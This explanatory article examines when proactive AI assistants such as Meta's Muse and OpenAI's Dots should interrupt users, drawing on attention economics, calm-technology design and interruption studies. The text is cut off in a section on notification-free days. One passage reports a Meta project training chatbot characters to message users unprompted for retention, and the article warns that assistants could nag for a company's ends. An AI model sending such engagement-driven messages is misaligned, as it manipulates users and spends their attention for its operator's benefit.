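# When a Proactive AI Assistant Should Speak: Interruption Cost, Calm Technology and Harm to Attention

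## Proactive assistants and the attention they use

A proactive AI assistant is a program that can contact its user, or do work for them, without waiting for a request. An ordinary chatbot replies when someone types a question, so the person has chosen the moment and is ready to read. A proactive assistant keeps running after the person leaves. With their permission, it can check an inbox, a calendar or a shop's website, and it sends a message when it finds something. Phones and computers have produced alerts for decades, such as those for new email or a low battery. The newest assistants run on large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, so they can monitor almost anything a person can describe and write their own messages about it.

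A *proactive message* is a message that an assistant sends without a request from the user at that moment, even if it answers an earlier request. Suppose someone asks an assistant in March to look out for a cheaper apartment, and it texts them about one in May while they are talking with their manager. The text is proactive because the user asked for news about apartments but didn't ask to receive it at that moment.

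### Dots and Muse

Two assistants of this kind reached a wide public in the autumn of 2026. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced Muse on 8 September, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) described it as more proactive than typical chatbots. People write to it in its own app or in WhatsApp. According to Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse remembers details a person mentioned only once and can make suggestions unprompted. It can turn a recipe video the person saved on Instagram into a grocery list or suggest a menu for a dinner party. On longer jobs, Muse keeps working after the person closes the app and contacts them when something changes or when it needs approval.

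Muse spread quickly. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts. That took about a month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). The number of accounts doesn't show how many of those people still use Muse or how often it writes to them.

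OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, answered on 29 September with Dots, which its *Introducing dots* calls "always-on agents". (An agent here is a program that carries out multi-step tasks.) Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud. A user gives it a goal and sets limits on what it may do alone, and the dot contacts the user when it needs attention or more detail (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse*). At first, the cheapest individual plan that included Dots cost $100 a month. On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

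Dots report back on the jobs people give them and also "find ways to help before you ask", according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. In its examples, a dot might notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, or spot a clash in the shifts at a volunteer event. It might also find that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user approves.

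Both companies limit what their assistants can do alone. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that a dot's unsolicited research runs on read-only tools, which cannot send messages, change anything in a connected app or control a browser. Purchases need the user's approval, and users must change their own passwords. Muse also asks the user before it sends an email or buys something. These rules protect accounts and money but do much less to protect attention. Approval requests even use more of it, because they will often be proactive messages too.

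### Three decisions behind one message

*OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes one of OpenAI's demonstrations, in which a dot detects that its user is still at work at dinnertime. The dot checks the calendar, then offers a choice of two meals for delivery, with the price of each. After the user picks one, the dot shows the order details and waits for approval before placing the order.

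A person or a program had to decide three things before that suggestion appeared. One was whether to speak at all, and when. The dot could have sent the message at six o'clock, or at half past seven when the user stopped typing, or not at all, on the assumption that adults know when they are hungry.

The channel also affects how much attention a message takes. A message that makes a phone buzz on a meeting-room table takes much more attention than the same message left in an app until the person next opens it. A dot can write to its user in ChatGPT or in the workplace messaging programs Slack and Microsoft Teams. In late October, OpenAI began testing text messages with some US subscribers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced that a dot would text its user "proactively with updates that may be relevant".

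The content of the message is also a choice. The dot in the demonstration offered two options with their prices. It could have offered ten, or only the most expensive. It could also have offered no food and instead written that its user had skipped dinner again and that it was getting worried. All of these messages rest on the same observation about the evening, and they could arrive at the same second through the same app.

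The three decisions affect each other. A short, clear message is less disruptive at a bad time than a long, puzzling one, and timing matters less when the channel is silent. But a system can make one decision well and another badly, so it helps to judge them separately.

### Why attention runs short

Herbert Simon, an American scholar of organizations and decision-making who later won the Nobel prize in economics, described the central problem long before proactive AI assistants existed, in his 1971 essay *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*. His neighbors had bought their daughter two rabbits, one male and one female, and soon the neighborhood had many rabbits and little lettuce. Simon argued that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, much as rabbits consume lettuce. In his best-known line, he wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty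 of attention". A Conversable Economist blog post, *Economics of information overload* (2015), reproduces the main passages of the essay.

Simon also argued in the essay that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient. He used to urge his friends to work out what the *New York Times* cost them once they counted the hours they spent reading it. The answer usually alarmed them, though not enough to make them cancel their subscriptions. The same calculation applies to an assistant. If Muse sent one message a day to each of 10 million people, and each message took ten seconds to read, Meta would pay only for the computing, while the recipients would together spend about 28,000 hours a day reading.

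Organizations tend to overlook how much attention it takes to read the information they send. In *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, Caulfield (2018) quotes Simon's story of a foreign ministry whose teletype machines fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The ministry bought much faster printers, but apparently nobody considered whether the officials receiving the messages, including the minister, could read any faster.

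Simon concluded from this that a new machine or department reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if it absorbs more information that people used to receive than it produces, or, in his words, "if it listens and thinks more than it speaks". An assistant that goes through forty emails and sends one text about the email that matters meets this condition only if its user then stops reading the other thirty-nine. A user who doesn't trust the assistant enough to do that will read all forty emails and the text as well, and be worse off than before.

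Reading a message is also only part of the attention it requires. A person can read a text about a higher internet bill in four seconds and then spend an evening deciding whether to switch providers. Karl Deutsch, a political scientist who spoke on the same panel as Simon, objected to describing attention as a spotlight. In Caulfield's summary, Deutsch argued that a person who attends to something has to recognize that it deserves attention, keep track of it, work out what it resembles, choose a response, carry it out and learn from the result.

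### Interruption, distraction and attention harm

"Distracting" is a loose word for several kinds of loss, which happen on different time scales.

An *interruption* happens when a message draws someone's attention away from what they are doing. Its cost is the resulting harm, such as lost time, mistakes or stress, and can be expressed as the amount of money they would pay to avoid it. For example, an accountant halfway down a column of numbers hears the phone, looks at it, and then has to find the right row again. The accountant might lose ten seconds or get the total wrong.

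A *distraction*, in the narrower sense used here, outlasts the interruption. The accountant puts the phone away but keeps thinking about the message, which was about a child's school, for the next quarter of an hour. Or the accountant picks up the phone to read one message and ends up looking at holiday photographs. The assistant's part ended when the message arrived, so measuring how quickly the user dismissed it would leave out most of the lost attention.

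*Attention harm* is lasting or cumulative damage from demands on attention: work that never gets a long enough stretch of time, persistent stress, or hours with a product that the person would rather have spent another way. Adding up the time interruptions take doesn't measure this harm, because their spacing also matters. Forty messages that take five seconds each use just over three minutes of a day. If they are spread evenly over eight hours, one arrives every twelve minutes, so a person whose work needs an unbroken hour won't get one.

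Messages that interrupt nothing can also harm attention as they build up. An assistant might write only in the evening, when its user has nothing to do. Each message would have an interruption cost near zero, but the user could still spend an hour a night with the product and wish they hadn't. Conversely, many interruptions do no lasting harm, and some are welcome, such as a call telling someone they have left the stove on.

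### Expected value

An assistant can't be sure that a message will turn out to be useful, and it usually can't be sure what its user is doing, so it can't be certain that the message is worth the interruption. The standard way to compare options under this uncertainty is by *expected value*, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

The discounted television can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the shop refunds the $300 difference and an 80 percent chance that it refuses. The expected value of asking is 0.2 × $300 plus 0.8 × $0, which is $60. The user gets either $300 or nothing from any one request, and $60 is the average over many such requests.

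The expected cost is calculated the same way. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the user is presenting to a client and would pay $50 to keep the phone quiet, and a 90% chance that they are doing nothing much and wouldn't mind. The expected cost of a text is then 0.1 × $50, or $5. Compared with a benefit of $60, that makes sending the text look like an easy decision.

This is harder than it looks, because the $60 is the value of hearing about the discount at all. If the shop accepts claims for another week and the user is going to open the app at six o'clock anyway, a text at two o'clock gains them almost nothing, but the interruption still costs $5. The assistant should therefore compare the cost of the interruption with the value of knowing now rather than later. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, turned that comparison into formulas in the late 1990s.

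The arithmetic is simple, but supplying the inputs, including the chance of a refund and the $50, is difficult. If the chance of a refund is 1 percent instead of 20 percent, the expected gain drops to $3, which is less than the cost of sending the text, even if the user would never find out otherwise.

### When the assistant is also the author

Horvitz's models are one of two older bodies of work on this problem. The other is calm technology, a school of design from the 1990s that tries to keep information at the edge of people's attention until they need it. Both date from a time when the content of messages mostly came from outside the software. A colleague wrote the email, or an airline posted the delay, and the software chose when and how to show it. The software could misjudge how important an email was, but it couldn't rewrite the email to make it seem more important.

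A language-model assistant chooses the subject of a message, writes it, and decides when to send it. The message often reports a fact, such as a price drop, but sometimes it doesn't. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* describes an earlier Meta project, uncovered by Business Insider, to have chatbot characters write to people first. The training guidelines, which named user retention among the project's aims, included a sample message from a character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic". The character hoped the user was having "a harmonious day" and asked about new favorite soundtracks. No event prompted such a message, so it is hard to say what the "value of knowing now" would mean for it.

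The speakers of 1971 did recognize that a message's content can do harm. Martin Shubik, an economist on the panel, remarked that it is easy to swindle people by giving them financial details they don't understand, a passage Caulfield also quotes. To protect himself against fast talkers, Simon followed his father's rule of never signing anything in the presence of a salesman, because by the next day one has usually found the hole in the argument. This rule about timing works because the customer applies it. A proactive assistant, however, both chooses when to speak and writes the message. Can good timing still limit the harm a message does when the same system also controls how persuasive or emotionally charged the message is?

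## Calm technology and messages at the edge of attention

Calm technology is mainly a theory of how devices should present information, and secondarily of when. Mark Weiser and John Seely Brown developed it at PARC, Xerox's research laboratory, because they expected computers to multiply. Many people had once shared each mainframe, and then each person had a PC. In the next era, which they expected to overtake the PC between about 2005 and 2020, each person would have many computers, including ones in light switches and microwave ovens. People can tolerate one machine that needs their full attention, but not a houseful of them. Weiser and Brown (1996) wrote in *The Coming Age of Calm Technology* that "if computers are everywhere they better stay out of the way". When they first presented the theory, Weiser and Brown (1995) described their thoughts as "still incomplete and perhaps even a bit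 confused".

### Center and periphery

The theory divides attention into the *center*, which is whatever a person is attending to, and the *periphery*, which Weiser and Brown define as "what we are attuned to without attending to explicitly". The periphery can contain very important things, such as the sound of a car's engine. A driver attends to the road, the radio or a passenger and doesn't listen to the engine, but notices at once if it makes a strange noise, so the driver must have been keeping track of it all along.

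A calm technology moves easily between the periphery and the center of attention, and Weiser and Brown gave two reasons why this calms people. First, people can keep track of many more things in the periphery than at the center, because a large part of the brain processes what they sense but don't attend to. Second, people can take control of something in the periphery by moving it to the center. For example, awkward sentences can tire a reader who doesn't know why they are tired. Once the reader notices the sentences, they can find a better book, or carry on knowing what is wrong.

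Later work narrowed the argument about capacity. In *Peripheral Interaction*, Bakker, van den Hoven and Eggen treat attention as a finite supply of mental resources. The activity that uses most of them is the center, and everything else the person is doing is the periphery. Practice reduces the resources an activity needs, which is why people can walk and talk at the same time. But two activities can't use the same resource at once. A driver can listen to the radio while watching the road, but can't look at the road and a navigation screen together. The spare capacity is therefore mostly in the senses that the main task leaves free. Because primary school teachers spend much of the day watching children, the devices Bakker and colleagues designed for them used sound and touch as well as lights.

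Weiser and Brown's clearest example of control is a window between an office and a hallway. The person inside sees colleagues leaving for lunch, or notices the same visitor looking in for the third time during a phone call, and decides whether to respond. In an open-plan office, a visitor standing beside the desk gets attention immediately because ignoring them would be rude. Weiser and Brown wanted "the individual, not the environment" to move things between the center and periphery of attention. A text from a proactive assistant is more like the visitor at the desk, because the assistant has moved it to the center.

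Their best-known example is the Dangling String, by the artist Natalie Jeremijenko, eight feet of plastic hanging from a small motor in the ceiling. The motor was connected to a network cable and twitched with every bit of data that passed. The string moved slightly every few seconds when the network was quiet and whirled around noisily when traffic was heavy. It drew attention at first because it was odd, then became part of the background, and people in many offices could see or hear how busy the network was. A screen can show the same traffic, but Weiser and Brown objected that its symbols take interpretation and "do not peripheralize well", which is a problem for an assistant whose main output is text.

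### Case's eight principles

Amber Case, a designer and writer, turned the theory into a set of principles in a 2015 book. *We are not bad at technology* (Case, 2016) lists eight principles. Technology should require as little attention as possible, inform people and create calm, make use of the periphery, and amplify the best of technology and humanity. It can communicate but doesn't need to speak. It should work even when it fails, be no more than the problem requires, and respect social norms.

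The principle about speech adds the most to Weiser and Brown's account. Case recounts that several car makers in the 1980s installed a recorded voice that announced "Your door is ajar!" whenever someone left a door open. Customers hated it, and BMW switched to a gentle tone the following year. Case considers a voice overkill for so little information. She distinguishes low-resolution updates, which a light or tone can carry, from high-resolution ones that need someone's full attention. She describes the light on a MacBook's power cord as orange during charging and green otherwise, which is enough because the owner rarely needs to know more.

 

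Case (2024), in *Roomba*, argues that people take in the chime and light used by an early robot vacuum cleaner faster than spoken words. If a product does need a voice, she advises making it "responsive but not proactive" so that the user controls when they engage with it, which rules out an assistant that speaks first.

Case is a designer, and she supports these guidelines more with product examples than with experiments. She calls them "not hard-and-fast rules" and makes an exception for fire alarms, which should take a person's full attention. Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya (2026), in *Equanimity in HRI*, applied all eight guidelines to household robots and acknowledged that their approach still needs rigorous experimental testing.

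### What a calm assistant would do

Suppose an assistant is looking for a cheaper apartment for its user. Under these principles, it would show its status without text, such as with a small gray dot in the corner of the screen that turns green when the search finds a match. The user would open the listing when they wanted the details. The assistant would save sound and speech for urgent news, such as a landlord offering a last viewing that starts in half an hour. The user could dismiss any message with a single tap, without replying or explaining why.

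The gray dot would be useful even on days when the search found nothing. Case argues that people relax when they know a system is working and will alert them if it needs them. An Uber customer can order a car and put the phone away until it buzzes. Similarly, someone who trusts the gray dot can stop checking the listings, and the assistant then meets Simon's condition of absorbing more information than it passes on.

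The principles rank channels from quiet to loud and match them to urgency, which works well at the extremes, but they give no rule for a particular moment. Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya would not let residents override a warning about a gas leak, but would let them choose whether to receive reminders to turn off the lights. An alert about a promising apartment falls in between. Whether it justifies a buzz at ten past two depends on how soon someone else will take the apartment, how badly the user wants to move, and whether they are in the middle of a job interview. Case promises an alert "at the appropriate time" but gives no method for finding that time, which Horvitz attempts to do with his models.

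### Lights, labels and sentences

A green dot has one meaning, which the user already knows, but a sentence from a language model is usually new, so the user has to read it. Reading takes visual attention and language skills, which most office work already uses. Hearing the sentence aloud is no better for someone in a conversation.

Maglio and Campbell (2000), in *Tradeoffs in Displaying Peripheral Information*, had people edit documents while a secondary display showed news headlines. The headlines scrolled continuously, scrolled and paused, or faded in. All three versions distracted people from editing, and none helped them remember the news better than the others. D. Scott McCrickard and colleagues ran similar tests with people who were browsing the web, a less demanding task, and found no significant effect on their performance. Peripheral text may therefore do the most harm when the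 main task is hard. But the headlines were animated, so the distraction in the editing experiments may have come partly from the movement rather than from the effort of reading.

People can take in written words at the edge of their attention. Case quotes a passage in which Weiser presents writing as a model for computing, because street signs, shop signs and even candy wrappers carry information that is "ready for use at a glance". Drivers recognize a stop sign without spelling it out because they have seen the same word on the same red background thousands of times. A label such as "Search running" or "2 new" could become just as easy to take in, and work like an indicator light, if it always appeared in the same place with the same wording.

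Even simple signals take time to learn. CawClock, a device by Bakker and colleagues, played animal sounds while a class worked on a timed task, and added more animals as the end approached. A teacher who tried it for two weeks could easily tell from the animal which period was running, but she still had to look at the clock to see how much time was left. If an assistant rewords its labels, with "New match" on Monday and "You'll love this one" on Tuesday, its user has no consistent signal to learn.

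Summaries reduce reading, but they can make a message harder to put aside. "Landlord has a question about your application" takes two seconds to read, but few people who want the apartment could then go straight back to work. "Call me" is shorter than "Call me about Sunday lunch, no hurry" and much more worrying. There are far more ways to make text compelling than a light, which can do little besides change color or blink. A quiet channel therefore protects attention much less if the assistant can put any text there.

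### Calm Agent and its fading pills

*Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the theory to agents that run side tasks, such as playing background music while someone writes a paper. The music may play for hours, but the writer wants to give it only a few seconds of attention at a time. With a chatbot, each adjustment can mean opening the conversation, rereading it to see what is going on, and typing a request.

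Calm Agent offers three kinds of visit instead. In *Delegate*, the user states or revises a goal in words. In *Adjust*, they use an existing control, such as a pause button. In *Check*, they look at the state of the task without giving an instruction. When the agent needs something, the user can respond in the same three ways, by inspecting the question, answering it in words or pressing a button.

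A shared record connects these visits to the work going on in the background. Jin and colleagues write each task as

*T* = ⟨*G*, *C*, *S*, *A*, *H*⟩

where *G* is the goal, *C* the constraints, *S* the observable state, *A* the available actions and *H* the history of what the agent has done. Delegating can change *G* and *C*, adjusting invokes an action in *A*, and checking reads *S*. The agent can update *S* and *H* while the user is busy elsewhere.

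The record helps the system work out when the display needs to change. If the writer asks for instrumental jazz, the goal changes but the pause button can stay where it was. When the next track starts, only the title changes. The writer can reuse what they learned the last time they looked, so a glance may be enough.

Jin and colleagues built Orvlet, a desktop prototype that shows each task as a small "pill" at the edge of the screen, with a label, a status and one main action. If the pills are collapsed and nothing needs attention, they turn semi-transparent after three seconds. They become solid again when the pointer reaches them, and hovering over one opens a card with more controls. If the agent lacks information, its question appears at the edge of the screen without moving the cursor to the reply box, so someone in mid-sentence can keep typing. The question stays until the user reads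 or dismisses it.

This is close to what Case's principles would suggest, but the demonstrations are easy cases for the design. They include music playback, clocks for Beijing and London with a countdown, a software repository's star count, and the share prices of Apple and Tesla. Each fits into a number or a short status, whereas apartment listings don't because the user has to compare them. *Calm Agent* is a position paper with a prototype and no user study, so there is no evidence yet that the pills distract people less than a chat window would.

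Jin and colleagues leave open the problem of when to ask questions. Several reasonable requests from different tasks can arrive one after another, and grouping them would reduce interruptions but might delay an urgent one. Learning from the user's behavior isn't straightforward either, because someone who ignores a notification doesn't necessarily want silence.

### Agents that overhear

Orvlet's user has told it what to do, but the agents surveyed in *Overhearing LLM Agents* (Zhu and Callison-Burch, 2025) listen to people talking to each other and infer what might help. In one scenario, a teacher leads a discussion about photosynthesis while an agent notices what the students don't understand and prepares diagrams for the smart board.

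Zhu and Callison-Burch argue that people in the middle of a conversation have no time to inspect wordy output, so in their design the user never sees the model's ordinary written output. The model writes only to reason, and it reaches people by calling functions that developers have defined, such as one that displays a diagram or proposes a calendar entry. Zhu and Callison-Burch want suggestions that users can verify at a glance, dismiss easily, edit and undo. They also want a queue that puts urgent suggestions first and drops outdated ones. Limiting the model to these functions also leaves less room for persuasive wording, provided that the functions don't pass along whatever the model writes.

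The agent must still choose when to show something, which Zhu and Callison-Burch list as an unsolved research challenge. One alternative is to wait for the user to press a button. They cite an earlier study by Zhu, Osgood and Callison-Burch in which this approach produced one-fifth as many activations as an always-active agent. That would mean far fewer interruptions, but people can't ask for help when they don't realize they need it.

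An agent that demands little attention may still intrude heavily on privacy. To overhear a conversation, it has to process the speech of everyone present, including people who never agreed to it. Zhu and Callison-Burch cite a survey in which fewer than half of respondents would have felt comfortable with an always-listening device recording in this way.

### Should technology be calm at all?

Yvonne Rogers, a researcher in human-computer interaction, thought the field had put too much emphasis on calm. *Moving on from Weiser's Vision of Calm Computing* (Rogers, 2006) discusses Weiser's story of Sal, an executive and single mother whose alarm clock offers her coffee as she stirs and whose computers help her avoid traffic jams. Rogers compares Sal's life to that of Victorian aristocrats with invisible servants.

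Rogers objected partly on practical grounds, arguing that computers can serve people like this only if they can tell what people want, and that human behavior is too varied and subtle for that. She imagined a television that switches itself on because someone reading a book has stared into space for a moment. She also asked whether people would want such a life even if the technology worked, since those who leave remembering and planning to machines may get worse at both. She proposed a shift "from proactive computing to proactive people", with devices that help people learn, investigate and create. In Ambient Wood, a project she described, children explored a woodland with sensors and handmade listening devices.

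The practical part of Rogers's objection has weakened since 2006. A dot that reads a calendar and detects that its user is working through dinner has some of the context she thought machines would lack, though it may still choose a bad moment. Her worry about lost abilities has grown more serious as assistants have become more capable. A user who lets an assistant find, compare and shortlist apartments saves an evening but may learn much less about the neighborhoods.

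Weiser and Brown had already answered part of this objection by writing that "not all technology need be calm," since hardly anyone would play a calm videogame. Keeping side tasks quiet can also help people become absorbed in the main one. Orvlet's writer, for example, should be absorbed in the manuscript, and a more stimulating music player wouldn't help. Rogers didn't want to discard Weiser's main idea that computers should appear when people need them and disappear when they don't. The remaining disagreement is about which activities people should treat as side tasks.

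Technology that engages people, in Rogers's sense of making them think and act, can also strain their attention. She saw promise in devices that help people change their habits by reaching them at "critically weak moments", perhaps with "constant but gentle 'nagging'". She had in mind people who controlled the device and wanted to change. But an assistant that writes its own messages could nag for other purposes, including those of the company that runs it.

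Akhtar (2026) makes a criticism close to Rogers's. In *Reflective Computing*, Akhtar reviewed 134 interactive systems from the past thirty years and argued that no existing school of design, including calm technology, makes reflection its main aim. In 51 of the designs, the system set the pace. A proactive assistant also chooses what its user gets to notice, whereas Weiser and Brown's driver could hear the engine directly and their office window showed everyone who walked past. If the assistant passes over an apartment that its user would have loved, they will see no sign of it at the edge of the screen.

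## What interruptions cost people

Whether an assistant should buzz someone at ten past two with news of an apartment depends partly on how much the buzz disrupts them. Psychologists began to study interruptions in the 1920s. Bluma Zeigarnik reported that people remembered interrupted tasks better than completed ones, and Maria Ovsiankina found that people returned to interrupted tasks if nobody stopped them. Later researchers argued over whether Zeigarnik's effect was reliable. Few of them studied how easily people resume a task, which matters more for designing alerts.

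### Losing one's place

Gillie and Broadbent (1989), in *What makes interruptions disruptive?*, tested whether an interruption's harm depends on its length, its complexity or its similarity to the main task. Volunteers played a computer game in which they memorized a list of five or seven items to collect, then moved around a small area, working out where to find each one, such as bread at the baker's. In six of the twelve rounds, another task replaced the game partway through. Each of the four experiments had ten players and used a different interruption.

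| Interruption | Length | Seconds per item, uninterrupted rounds | Seconds per item, interrupted rounds | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sums, such as 27 + 56 | 30 seconds | 18.5 | 20.8 | No |
| Easy sums | 2¾ minutes | 19.3 | 21.8 | No |
| Reading 32 words aloud, then recalling them | 2¾ minutes | 18.4 | 21.7 | Yes |
| Sums with letters in place of digits | About 51 seconds | 22.4 | 26.0 | Yes |

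The last row covers only the items players collected after the interruption, or after the same point in an uninterrupted round. The other rows cover whole rounds.

Gillie and Broadbent concluded that interruptions disrupt people when they are complex or similar to the main task, and that length alone makes little difference. Their evidence on length is weak, though, because an experiment with ten people can easily miss a moderate effect. Players also took over two seconds longer per item in the rounds with easy sums, compared with just over three in the rounds with word lists. The word-list result is odd, because players seem to have been slower in those rounds even before the interruption.

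The coded sums are better evidence because players slowed down after them even though they could decide when to start, and so had time to rehearse what they still needed to collect. A proactive message that takes some working out, such as a question about whether a lower rent would make up for a longer commute, may therefore disrupt the user's work even if they finish a sentence before reading it.

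The timing of an interruption also matters. In *Notification, Disruption, and Memory*, Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz (2001) had 16 people each search 64 lists of book titles. They were sometimes given the exact title and sometimes only a description, such as a book about Ramses II and the Nile. During half of the searches, an instant message arrived with a multiplication or division problem, which they had to solve before going on.

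Messages slowed both kinds of search, but they did more harm when people were looking for an exact title, which was the easier task. Cutrell and colleagues had seen the same pattern in an earlier experiment. They suspected that people who skim quickly for a few letters have trouble resuming after an interruption. An assistant that interrupts only during easy work could therefore interrupt when it does more harm.

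Searchers who forgot what they were looking for could press a button to see it again. They pressed it more often after a message, especially one that arrived near the start of the list, perhaps because it gave them less time to memorize the target. Cutrell and colleagues suggested holding messages back when someone has just begun a task. But their participants had to deal with every message, while people at work can ignore some.

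Even a brief interruption can make people lose their place. Helen Hodgetts and Dylan Jones of Cardiff University interrupted people during a simple seven-step computer task. After a break of only five seconds, people took longer than normal on the next step, according to Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009).

### Alerts that nobody answers

A message can also distract people who never open it. In 2015, Stothart and two colleagues at Florida State University published an experiment in which they called or texted students' own phones during a test of sustained attention. More than 150 students took part, according to the Benton Institute's *Push Notifications Are as Distracting as Phone Calls*. Students whose phones made a sound made more errors than those whose phones stayed quiet, even though they didn't pick up their phones. The effect was about as large as that of using a phone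 in other experiments. But this kind of test requires constant vigilance, so it detects brief lapses that might make no difference to someone sorting receipts.

In *Attention hijacked*, Hippolyte Fournier, a psychologist at the University of Lausanne, and colleagues measured how long such a lapse lasts. *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications* (Dolan, 2026) explains that 180 university students had to name the color of the letters in words such as "blue" printed in red, while notifications popped up on the same screen. The researchers led 60 students to believe the messages came from their own phones. Another 60 knew the messages belonged to someone else, and the remaining 60 saw notifications too blurred to read.

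A notification slowed students in all three groups for about seven seconds. It slowed students most if they thought the messages were their own, and those students slowed more for messages they badly wanted to check. One message can therefore disrupt someone more than another that arrives at the same moment with the same sound, because it looks more interesting.

A seven-second slowdown per notification is small. Fournier's students received just over 100 notifications a day on average, so even if every one arrived during demanding work, they would work somewhat more slowly for about twelve minutes a day, which is a smaller loss than twelve minutes of no work. Fournier still thinks the total matters. The students who received the most notifications and checked their phones most often also slowed down the most, while total screen time predicted little. This comparison between students can't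 show whether frequent alerts train people to react to them or people who react strongly leave more alerts switched on.

### The way back to work

Office workers have more freedom to leave a task than people in a laboratory, who return to it because the experimenter is waiting for them to finish. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged what 27 people at Microsoft did on their computers for two weeks, a total of 2,267 hours. The workers switched to the program that sent the alert within 15 seconds for 41 percent of email alerts and 71 percent of instant message alerts.

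After an email alert, workers took an average of nine and a half minutes to return to any of the programs they had left, and after an instant message they took eight. They rarely dealt with just the one message, and while they were away they opened, wrote and sent email at several times their earlier rate. Once they started to go back, those who had responded immediately to an email alert took another 16 and a half minutes on average to resume what they had been doing. After 27 percent of alerts, workers took more than two hours to resume work in the window they had just been using.

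The alerts may not have caused all of these long absences. Iqbal and Horvitz had no comparison group without alerts, and they assumed that an alert had caused any switch that followed within 15 seconds. Every worker they interviewed also habitually checked email without an alert. Workers who waited several minutes before responding stayed away about as long as those who responded at once, which suggests that email keeps people away, whatever prompted them to open it. Some of these workers also did useful work while they were away.

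The workers returned to a window sooner when at least three-quarters of it was still visible than when other windows covered most of it. A reminder at the edge of the screen can apparently help people return to their work, as well as draw them away from it.

### Where the 23 minutes come from

Popular articles often say that people need about 23 minutes to recover from an interruption. The figure matches one that Gloria Mark, who studies office work at the University of California, Irvine, gave in an interview with Gallup. Her team had followed 36 office workers, including managers, analysts and developers, for three days each and timed their activities to the second. When the workers resumed interrupted work the same day, they took an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds to return to it.

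*No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005) reported a similar average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds, based on more than 700 hours of observing 24 people at a company that provided technology and accounting services to financial firms. For outside interruptions, such as a phone call or a visitor, the average was 22 minutes and 37 seconds.

Both averages measure the time between leaving a piece of work and going back to it. People spent most of that time on other things, and the workers in the 2005 study dealt with an average of 2.26 other areas of work before they returned. Someone who stops writing a report to take a client's call, then fixes a problem for a colleague and reopens the report 25 minutes later, may have worked well the whole time. Mark and colleagues didn't measure how long people needed to regain their concentration after they returned, which is what most people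 understand by "recover".

The average is also a poor guide to a typical interruption. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the times varied, was almost 55 minutes, more than twice the average. Some very long absences probably pulled the average up, while many people returned much sooner. Mark and colleagues left out interruptions about the work people were already doing, as well as the nearly one quarter of interrupted work that people didn't resume that day.

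Retellings describe this gap as a struggle to return to work. The American Management Association's *Is Multitasking Counterproductive?* says employees needed 25 minutes "to work their way back to the original task". A designer who counted 23 minutes of lost wages for every alert would be treating the time people spent on phone calls and finishing other jobs as waste.

The 2005 study also found that 52 percent of the interruptions came from the workers themselves, who stopped working on a task without any visible prompt. This result is less famous but matters more for assistants, because even an assistant that never spoke would not prevent those interruptions.

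### Working faster under pressure

Lost time is also a poor measure of cost if people can make up for it. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people, mostly German university students, play a human resources manager and answer three batches of twelve emails. They answered one batch without interruption. During the other two, a "supervisor" contacted them every two minutes by phone or instant message, asking either about staff or about something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to buy for 240 employees.

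Participants spent 22.8 minutes on the uninterrupted batch and between 20 and 21 minutes on each of the interrupted ones. When interrupted, they made no more errors and were just as polite. These times exclude conversations with the supervisor, so they don't show that interruptions helped anyone finish the inbox sooner. Participants also wrote less when interrupted. When the interruptions were questions about staff, for example, the emails were 7 percent shorter and the work took 11 percent less time, so shorter emails may explain a good part of the difference in time.

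People worked faster when they were interrupted, but they also felt more stressed. On a 20-point scale, average stress rose from 6.9 without interruptions to more than 9 with them. Frustration, time pressure and effort rose too. Mark and colleagues think that people who expect interruptions hurry to make up the time they know they will lose. These increases appeared after about 20 minutes of interrupted work, but a 90-minute session can't show whether people would get used to the interruptions or become more strained over a week.

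In the 2008 experiment, questions about staff were as stressful as questions about hot dogs. Workers in Mark's 2005 study described interruptions about their current work as helpful, so people may welcome these interruptions more without finding them less disruptive. Gillie and Broadbent's results on similarity don't settle whether a related topic makes an interruption less disruptive, because their experiments varied the kind of mental work the interruption required, while the 2008 experiment varied only the topic.

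Participants who scored high on openness to new experiences finished the interrupted batches sooner. Unexpectedly, those who said they needed a lot of structure did too. Together, these two traits explained 14 percent of the variation in finishing times. But the analysis didn't account for how fast each person worked without interruptions, so these participants may have just been quicker at email.

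Stress also shows up in ordinary office work, where its causes are harder to identify. *The Cost of Email Use in the Workplace* (2016) followed 40 office workers for two working weeks using computer logs, daily surveys and wearable sensors. Workers who spent more time on email felt less productive and were more stressed, and difficulty focusing accounted for part of the link between email and productivity. But a crisis at work can fill an inbox and raise stress on the same day, so the link between email and stress doesn't prove that email caused the stress.

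### Days without notifications

In *Productive, Anxious, Lonely*, Pielot and Rello (2017) studied the effects of alerts over a longer period by asking 30 volunteers to turn off notifications on all their devices for 24 hours. The volunteers were mostly office workers, students and university staff. The study had been planned for a full week, but many people refused to go without notifications for that long. The researchers compared the quiet day with an ordinary one, and half of the volunteers had the quiet day first so that the order wouldn't distort the comparison.

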